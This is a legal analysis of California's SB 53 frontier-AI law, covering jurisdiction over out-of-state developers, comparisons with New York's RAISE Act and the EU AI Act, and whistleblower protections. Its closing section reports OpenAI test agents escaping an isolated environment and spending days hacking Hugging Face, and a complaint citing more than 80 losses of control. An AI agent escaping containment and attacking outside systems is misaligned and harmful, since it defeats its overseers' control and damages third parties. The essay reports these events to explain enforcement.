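The duty to submit internal-use summaries may be harder to enforce against a company based outside California. Suppose a company in Austin sells one model to Californians and uses a more powerful one only in its own laboratory. A claim that it failed to report on the laboratory model has little to do with its sales of the other model. The nearest Supreme Court precedent, *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), favours the company. In that case, hundreds of people from other states joined Californians in suing a drug company in California over a medicine it sold there. The company also had research laboratories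 in the state, but the court would not let the out-of-state plaintiffs' claims proceed, because they had neither obtained the medicine nor suffered harm in California. California could answer that the violation is the failure to send a document to a Californian agency. That argument is reasonable, but the state would not need it against a company headquartered in San Francisco.

A company's staff in California can matter even if its headquarters is elsewhere. SpaceX, for example, is at home in Texas, but if its AI unit is still a separate company directed from Palo Alto, that unit is at home in California. If SpaceX has completely absorbed the unit, California can still rely on specific jurisdiction for claims about what people in the Palo Alto offices do, because that conduct occurs in the state.

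California might win a civil penalty against a developer and still be unable to collect it in another state. The Constitution requires states to honour each other's court judgments, but the Supreme Court has recognised an exception for penal judgments since *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A civil penalty owed to a state for a public wrong may fall within that exception.

| Developer's base | Why a Californian court could hear the case | How the state could collect a penalty |
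| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | The company is at home there, so the court can hear any claim | From its offices and bank accounts |
| Texas | The claim relates to its Californian users or staff | From any Californian assets; a Texan court might refuse to help |
| London | The claim relates to its Californian users or staff | From any Californian assets; English courts do not enforce foreign states' penalties |
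| Hangzhou | The claim relates to its Californian users | From any Californian assets, which might be few; help from Chinese courts is very unlikely |

In practice, a large developer in Texas or London would probably pay a $1 million penalty under SB 53. The sum is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and refusing to pay would damage its business in California. This leverage comes from access to California's market, so it is weakest against a company with few paying customers in the state, such as one that gives its models away for anyone to download.

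### Whether the act applies to conduct elsewhere

A court with jurisdiction over a company must still decide whether SB 53 covers the company's conduct. California courts presume that a state law does not apply to events outside the state unless its wording, purpose, subject or history shows that the legislature intended it to. SB 53's wording does not show whether the legislature intended this, because it does not specify where the regulated conduct must occur.

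The presumption that California statutes don't apply outside the state can limit its power even over its own companies. *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) concerned instructors from Colorado and Arizona who worked for Oracle, a software company then headquartered near San Francisco. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered full days they worked in California. But it held that the state's unfair competition law did not cover overtime they worked in other states, even though managers at headquarters had made most of the decisions about whether they qualified for overtime pay. The court reasoned that the unlawful act was the failure to pay, and that the location of Oracle's headquarters alone did not show that this happened in California.

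In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that the state's securities law protected investors who had bought their shares in other states, because the alleged manipulation took place in California. The investors had accused a San Jose company of manipulating its share price with misleading statements.

The outcome in both cases depended on where the wrongful act happened. For a developer in San Francisco, that is nearly always California, because that is where its managers write the framework, approve public statements and decide whether to report an incident. *Diamond* is especially useful for enforcing the rule against false statements, because it lets the state act against a misleading claim made in San Francisco no matter who reads it. A developer in Austin could argue that its failure to publish happened in Austin, and the state would reply that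 the missing report left Californian users uninformed.

The legislature's intent can be argued either way. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, and a catastrophe caused by a model from Texas or China could kill Californians as easily as one caused by a local model. The training-data law shows that legislators know how to limit a rule to products offered to Californians, so leaving that phrase out of SB 53 may have been deliberate. But the presumption against applying state law outside California exists for laws that don't specify their geographic reach, and the act's opening finding is about California's own companies and universities. A court would most likely choose a middle reading, in which the act covers models that a company develops, uses or offers in California. This would exempt very few frontier developers, but a company in Austin would not have to report on a model that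 never leaves its laboratory.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has not legislated, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. It forbids most state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. Courts can also use it to strike down a neutral law if the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefits. For some decades companies also argued that it barred almost any state law that in practice controlled conduct outside the state.

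The Supreme Court rejected most of that last argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated farms in places like Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that this effect made the ban almost automatically invalid, since many state laws affect how people behave elsewhere. They split over how to weigh the ban's burdens against its benefits, but a majority upheld the dismissal of the farmers' case.

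The decision only partly helps SB 53, because the pork law applied only to sales in California, while SB 53's duties apply to anyone who has trained a large enough model. In *Ross* the Supreme Court distinguished an earlier case about a state law that directly regulated transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state, and lower courts still strike down laws of that type. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), for example, a federal appeals court kept in place an order blocking a Minnesota law on drug prices because the law controlled sales outside the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that New York's version has an explicit territorial limit, which SB 53 lacks, and that this could help it survive such a challenge.

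California could argue that location makes SB 53 easier to defend. A state has clear authority over workplaces within its borders. If the act is a rule about how companies in San Francisco and Mountain View assess and report danger, it does not regulate other states, and California does not need *Ross* to defend it. The act also burdens Californian companies more than outsiders, whereas the pork law fell almost entirely on farmers who had no vote in California. Courts have less reason to suspect protectionism when most of the burden falls on a state's own leading industry.

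One difficulty with this argument is that the legislature did not write a rule about Californian workplaces, so a court would have to narrow the act first. Another is that a frontier developer's work is not all in one place. If a company directs a project from Palo Alto, trains the model in Memphis and tests it in London, a rule about the training or testing partly regulates conduct outside California. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015). A Californian law required art sellers who lived in the state to pay the artist a royalty, even when the sale took place in New York. The court struck that part down, holding that the seller's residence in California did not entitle the state to regulate a sale elsewhere. The later decision in *Ross* may have weakened this holding, but the case is still a reason not to assume that a state can regulate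 its residents' conduct wherever it occurs.

Confining a rule to Californian workplaces also offers less constitutional advantage than it did before 2023, because *Ross* made rules tied to sales much safer. The small gain in legal safety would come with a serious practical weakness, since this kind of rule is the easiest to escape by moving the work. SB 53's open wording avoids choosing between sales and workplaces by allowing either connection to support the act. If a court found that the act could not constitutionally apply to some distant developer, the rest of the act would survive, because it provides that an invalid "application" does not affect the others.

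A company's presence in California does not help the state answer some other objections. For instance, a company could make the same argument that compulsory safety reports violate its freedom of speech whether it was in San Francisco or Austin.

### The same duties without the headquarters

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was no more specific about place. It defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). That training had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.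 That was a sensible account of how the bill would have worked, but the definition of a developer was not limited to companies doing business in the state.

The missing territorial limit mattered more in SB 1047 because its duties were heavier. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and made operators of large computing clusters check what their customers meant to train. As worded, it could have let California forbid a Texas company to release a model in Florida. SB 53 kept the same territorial scope but reduced the constitutional risk by requiring less, since a duty to publish a report intrudes much less on other states.

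New York has since adopted most of SB 53's text. The state legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

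The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires nearly the same framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and about repeated breaches, which can cost $3 million each. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". That covers nearly every model sold to the public, because a chatbot that New Yorkers can use is presumably deployed there.

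The European Union's AI Act is the clearest of the four about territory. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the EU. Its strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 published models that probably reach the EU threshold.

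| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| Territorial wording for developers | None | None | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is |
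| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

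None of the nine developers has its headquarters in New York, and only Mistral has its headquarters in the EU, yet both governments have imposed duties much like California's, with larger penalties. This is strong evidence that a government can make companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents even if they are based elsewhere. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been based in Seattle, California could have passed the same law and expected much the same documents.

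Brookings argues that SB 53 sets a national standard because most big AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. The point about safety practices is sound, but it would apply to any large state that acted first. Hochul's decision to copy the text is a better sign of California's influence, though it probably appealed to her because developers would soon be complying with SB 53 anyway. Danny Tobey, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that SB 53 and the RAISE Act might become a de facto federal standard.

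New York and the EU have to do more than California to make sure they can reach companies based elsewhere. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement must list the company's headquarters, its New York offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The EU requires most providers from outside its territory to appoint a representative inside it. Both sets of rules rely on companies wanting to keep selling in those markets. SB 53 has no equivalent, perhaps because California's attorney general already knows where to find most of the companies concerned.

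The three laws differ most over models that a company never releases. The EU's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and the AI Act's preamble excludes most models used for purely internal purposes. New York requires internal-use summaries in almost the same words as California, but its act has a territorial limit. The act does not cover a model that a San Francisco company uses only in San Francisco, though it probably applies if engineers in the company's New York office use the model too. California has no such gap for companies based there, because the model, the people using it and the managers who must report on it are all in the state.

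The company writes those summaries itself, and the Office of Emergency Services has little way to check them except through people inside the company. SB 53 has a whistleblower chapter, and most of the employees it was written for work in California. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions, which Bores's office considered mostly unnecessary because of the state's existing labour law.

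## Whistleblower protection and employment law

A researcher who ran a developer's safety tests can tell California officials whether the company has described its unreleased models accurately. Whether she does so depends partly on what the company could do to her. In the United States, state employment law largely determines whether her employer can fire her, hold her to an agreement to stay silent, or stop her from joining a competitor.

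States mainly regulate jobs done within their borders, so California's power to protect whistleblowers at AI developers depends on where the employees work, which may not be where the company has its headquarters. California would have this power even if the developers had no customers in the state. Whistleblower protection can also affect a company that no employee ever reports, because managers have more reason to keep a safety commitment if employees could safely reveal a breach.

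### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned that February, testified at a US Senate hearing in September that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

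After the Vox report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In June 2024, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

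OpenAI was based in San Francisco throughout, but that did not prevent the agreements. State law already barred employers from adopting rules against reporting illegal conduct to the government, but it generally gave private-sector employees no comparable right to report conduct that was dangerous but legal. The company changed its terms because of press coverage and staff pressure, not state enforcement.

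### Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code

SB 53 responded to these concerns by adding three sections to California's Labor Code. Section 1107 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, shows that the scope of this definition is uncertain. In this part of the act, critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that cause only property loss, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk.

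The protections also apply only at frontier developers, a status that depends on how much computation a company has used, which it may not publish. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Employees at other companies might have had to work out whether the law applied to their employer.

Section 1107.1 protects two kinds of disclosure. A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. She can also report that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. In both cases she is protected if she has reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

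A covered employee can take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Covered employees can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly privacy committee's analysis describes a rule that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels lack any confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite correct.

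The act also bars a frontier developer from adopting, enforcing or entering into any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. OpenAI could not use its old exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but SB 53 probably would not stop it from holding her to a promise not to criticise the company in a newspaper. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how well the act protects someone who speaks up a year after leaving.

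The act forbids retaliation, which would very probably include cancelling a researcher's shares because she had gone to the attorney general. The San Francisco Public Press nevertheless criticises the act for failing to mention equity. Section 1107.2 says that a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price can't count towards the $1 billion that makes a risk catastrophic. The newspaper misreads this section as preventing whistleblowers from suing over such a fall.

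Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The California Legislature did not specify who should run the channel. LawAI warns that people may hesitate to use one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also warns that a company could often guess who wrote a report if few employees had access.

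All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting workplace notices and giving new and remote staff an equivalent, or by notifying employees in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law more broadly in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but counts this requirement among its strengths.

### What happens if a company retaliates

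If a developer fires a researcher three weeks after she reports a breach of its safety framework, citing poor work, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for legitimate reasons anyway. The company loses if its evidence of poor work is only slightly stronger than her evidence of good work.

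A covered employee who sues over her firing can ask for an injunction while the case continues, which might require the company to reinstate her. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees.

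SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million covers failures to publish and report, but not retaliation. LawAI cites the ordinary Labor Code penalty for retaliation of up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damages are probably a stronger deterrent, especially if the whistleblower has lost equity that was about to vest.

### Rules that protect other staff

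California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in any industry who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of the law. The report must go to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' notice to workers, the law covers violations of state or federal statutes and of local, state or federal rules.

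SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to AI staff by creating new legal duties that their employers could violate. A sales engineer who has good reason to think that a published safety report is false can report it to the state under section 1102.5, even though she is not a covered employee under section 1107.1. The special protection in section 1107.1 matters mainly for reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

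In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows the information, according to a law firm's summary on ELInfoNet, an employment law news service. This matters in a research laboratory, where a safety researcher's manager has often already seen the test results being reported. Since 2024 a related provision, section 98.6, has created a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of a protected report.

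Section 925 stops employers from avoiding these rules by contract. Employers cannot require people who primarily live and work in California to agree, as a condition of the job, to take claims that arose in California to a court or arbitrator elsewhere, or to give up the protection of California law for those claims. The employee can have such a clause set aside and recover legal fees. The rule does not cover employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the clause, which is likely true of some senior AI researchers.

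Section 925 doesn't stop a company from requiring private arbitration within California. Federal law strongly protects arbitration agreements, so the state can't simply ban them. A researcher might therefore win her case without the public or the legislature learning much about what she reported.

Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, with exceptions for people selling a business or leaving a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for agreements that restrict an employee only narrowly. Legislation in force since 2024 also makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete clause in an employment contract, and makes such clauses unenforceable regardless of where the worker signed them. These rules make speaking up less risky, because a researcher who loses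 her job at one laboratory can start at another the next week, although she cannot take her former employer's trade secrets with her.

### When California employment law follows the worker

Three decisions of the California Supreme Court suggest that a company could not escape these protections by moving its head office. The first was *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the overtime case, in which the outcome depended on where the visiting instructors worked rather than where they lived.

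Airline crews presented a harder problem because they work in several states on the same day. *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc* (Kruger, 2020) concerned pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but did most of their work in the air outside it, for an airline headquartered in Illinois. They wanted payslips that met Californian requirements. The court unanimously held that the requirements applied to people whose principal place of work was California. This normally means people who spend most of their working time there, or, if they don't spend most of it in any one state, people who have their base of work operations there.

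On the same day, the court decided a companion case about Delta, an airline based in Georgia. One of the flight attendants who sued Delta lived in Nevada but had a home airport in California, while another both lived and had his home airport in New York. Under the court's test, the Nevadan could get a payslip that complied with California law, but the New Yorker could not, even for pay periods in which he had landed in California. Delta conceded that its own location did not exempt it. Kruger (2020), in *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc*, accepted this and reasoned that exempting outside employers would encourage companies to avoid California law by moving their operations elsewhere.

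Both airline cases were about payslips, and the court said the answer could differ by statute. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a law firm's guide, makes the same point about *Ward*. A court might apply a whistleblower law more broadly, since it protects the public as well as the worker. The court is unlikely to apply such a law so narrowly that it excludes people who work full-time in San Francisco.

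### Four workers

The safety researcher in San Francisco is the simplest case. She works in California, so section 1102.5 protects her reports of illegal conduct. If assessing dangerous capabilities is part of her job, she is almost certainly a covered employee, and section 1107.1 protects her reports of catastrophic danger as well. Her employer can't stop her from joining a competitor or make her bring her claim in Texas.

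Her colleague does the same job for the same company from home in Austin. Because he works mainly in Texas, California's protections probably don't apply to him under the approach in *Ward*. Section 925 doesn't help him either, because he neither lives nor works in California. Texas has no general whistleblower law for private employees, and its courts allow companies to fire people for almost any reason. The main exception is being fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. Federal law might help him if he had reported certain wrongs, such as fraud against shareholders.

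An employee in Texas could argue that California law protects him. If managers in San Francisco decided to fire him, the retaliation arguably happened there, and SB 53 regulates what developers do but does not specify where the employee must work. Its requirement to notify remote staff suggests that the legislature meant to protect some of them, though it may have meant only those in California. But in *Sullivan*, the court held that decisions made by managers at headquarters were not enough to bring work in other states under California's unfair competition law. LawAI says that the Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. The company could choose that law in his contract, but a court might still decide that the whistleblower sections don't cover work done in Texas.

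The enforceability of non-compete clauses is similarly uncertain. Texas enforces reasonable ones, and it is unclear how far California's 2024 legislation can override that. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that stopped a former executive of a Massachusetts betting company from competing anywhere in the United States for a year, although he had moved to California to work for a rival.

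A Google DeepMind researcher in London depends on British law, which is more generous than SB 53 in some respects. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest. It also voids contract terms that prevent a protected disclosure, and it can protect workers who go to the press under strict conditions. But California's attorney general is not one of the regulators to whom British workers can most easily report, so a disclosure to that office would have to meet the same strict conditions.

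British courts also enforce reasonable non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had clauses lasting up to a year. If one of these researchers moves permanently to Mountain View, as some senior colleagues have, California employment law will apply to her new job.

The contractor tests models for dangerous capabilities from an office in San Francisco. Neither section protects contractors as such, but a company can't make someone a contractor just by calling them one. For most purposes, the Labor Code treats a worker as an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. The rule has exceptions for some professions and for dealings between businesses. A tester who has worked full-time for one laboratory for a year might well qualify as an employee,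 as LawAI suggests. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to companies, recommends that AI developers check their contractors' practices too, because California sometimes holds two companies jointly responsible as employers.

If the tester is instead employed by an independent evaluation company, Section 1102.5 may stop that company from punishing her. It probably doesn't stop the AI developer from ending the evaluation contract or refusing to let her test its next model.

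| Worker | Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Effect of moving the headquarters to Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher in San Francisco | Protected | Protected | Almost none |
| Remote colleague in Texas | Doubtful | Doubtful | Loses the best argument for protection |
| Google DeepMind researcher in London | British law applies | British law applies | Almost none |
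| Contractor in San Francisco | Protected if legally an employee | Protected if legally a covered employee | Almost none |

### If the headquarters moved and the staff stayed

A company that moved its headquarters to Austin but kept its researchers in San Francisco would remain subject to nearly all of these rules. Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 would still protect the researchers, and non-compete clauses would still be void. Section 925 would become more important, because a company based in Texas would have more reason to specify Texas law and Texas courts in its contracts.

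While an AI company is based in San Francisco, an employee in Austin could argue that retaliation against him happened in California. He would lose that argument if the managers who make such decisions moved to Texas. The location of the headquarters therefore matters more to the company's staff in other states than to its staff in California.

The protections could still become less valuable after a move. If the company did its new hiring in Austin, the share of its safety staff with Californian protection would fall every year, even if everyone in San Francisco stayed. The company could also give its most sensitive projects to teams elsewhere, and the employees with the best legal protection would then know less about those projects.

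### Criticisms and replies

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition. SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have protected contractors and advisers. The experts Newsom commissioned after the veto had also recommended covering contractors.

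Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use the protections unfairly against the companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. LawAI adds that the people responsible for managing a risk are often the best placed to judge it. This defence is reasonable for ordinary employees, who can still report violations under section 1102.5. It is much weaker for contractors, because they lack that protection and developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

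Catastrophic risk also has a very high threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It expects the difficulty of estimating such numbers to discourage reporting. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball".

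The act protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone has been hurt, although that newspaper says most reports are protected only afterwards. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the act uses those incidents to define who is a covered employee, not what she can report. She can report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", which may not have caused any harm yet. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was therefore right when he told the newspaper that he thought the law covered reports made before any harm.

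A newspaper compared SB 53 with federal aviation, railway and motor vehicle laws and found that those laws protect workers who report safety hazards more generally. California also already protects healthcare workers who report unsafe care, whether or not it is illegal. These precedents weaken the claim that SB 53 took a bold new step by protecting reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. A serious argument for this limit is that an employee who published details of how a model helps to make a weapon could make the danger worse. But OpenAI's agreements changed after journalists reported on them, and the state may do little with a private report. LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office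 of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. A law could protect public disclosure only after officials had failed to act, or when there was no time to wait for them.

### New York, the European Union and the federal bill

Since the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, AI staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's in two ways. It covers independent contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without a 50-casualty threshold. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

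New York copied SB 53's disclosure duties even though the companies are headquartered in California, and it can make OpenAI publish the same safety framework that California requires. But New York's labour law generally protects people who work in New York, so the state can't readily protect a researcher in San Francisco who reveals that the framework is false.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at their own jobs. It protects public disclosure if official channels have failed to respond properly or the danger to the public is imminent. Since August 2026 it has also applied to reports of violations of the EU AI Act. This helps a researcher at Mistral in Paris more than one at Anthropic in San Francisco. If the San Francisco researcher tells European officials about a breach of the AI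 Act, section 1102.5 may not protect her, because it covers violations of American law. She would be safer if she reported the conduct to California and it also violated SB 53, as a false statement about catastrophic risk might.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of the difference between American states. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators or members of Congress. A company that retaliated might have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, and it could not use confidentiality or arbitration agreements to avoid the act.

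Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The bill protects reports of dangers that break no law only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". It doesn't define that phrase, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also doesn't cover staff at outside evaluation organisations or protect foreign employees against threats to their immigration status. The only legal violations it covers are federal, so someone who reported a violation of SB 53 would still need California's protections unless the same facts also showed a serious danger.

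Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he chairs, reported that 22 groups had written in its favour and cited AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for it. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed it still in its first committee in June 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

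### Use of the protections so far

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 was publicly known by early December 2026. The closest case was brought under the older laws. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in Santa Clara County in June, alleges that xAI fired an engineer, Devin Kim, for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

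Kim joined xAI in Palo Alto in April 2024. According to the complaint, he repeatedly warned managers that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later found that it treated some racial groups worse than others. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told him AI safety was "useless". Ba fired him on 15 September 2025, the week he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks later.

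Kim's lawyers had to connect his warnings to existing laws. They cited a federal ban on giving bomb-making information to someone known to be planning violence, California's consumer protection laws, and a state policy statement against discrimination by AI. Under section 1107.1, Kim could have relied on the danger of biological weapons alone, if he had reasonable cause to think it reached the catastrophic threshold. He had moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025, so he would probably have been a covered employee. For his findings about racial bias, he would still have had to identify a law that xAI might have broken.

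The case also shows that the employer's legal home may matter little. The complaint describes SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as a Texan company, but bases the court's jurisdiction on xAI's headquarters in Santa Clara County and on Kim's job there. Kim could have brought the same claims if xAI had been based in Texas, as long as he still worked in Palo Alto. If he had worked in Texas for a Texan company, he would have had no comparable state law to rely on.

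Employment lawsuits can also give the state information that companies would not volunteer. Kim's complaint alleges that Ba misrepresented a Grok programming model to avoid safety tests required by EU law, and that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal. These allegations are public, so California's investigators can follow them up.

Reports that employees make privately to the state are harder to count. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The requirement doesn't cover reports from other staff under section 1102.5, or concerns that companies resolve internally. A low number in the first report could mean that employees saw few serious dangers, that they were afraid to report them, or that they reported them to someone else.

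## Investigating and suing a company based in the state

An attorney general can demand a company's records without waiting for an employee to come forward, and can sue if the office thinks the company has broken the law. California did both to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment in July and spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

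Several states with no frontier developer also investigated or sued OpenAI in 2026. Their cases show how much a state can do to the company without hosting its headquarters.

### From the investigation to the lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was preparing for cases against AI companies before the attack. In February he was setting up an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was at the time investigating xAI over sexual images Grok had generated of people without their consent, and had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January.

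Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Politico's reporting. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

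California law lets the attorney general subpoena a company before filing a lawsuit. If the company does not fully comply, the attorney general can ask a state judge to order it to do so, and the judge can punish further refusal as contempt of court.

On 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. Because OpenAI is headquartered in the city, jurisdiction is not in doubt, and California's venue rules allow a suit against a corporation in the county where it has its principal place of business.

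Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post.

### What OpenAI handed over

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information. The company allegedly supplied blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

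The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This was important information, but the state did not learn what happened each time.

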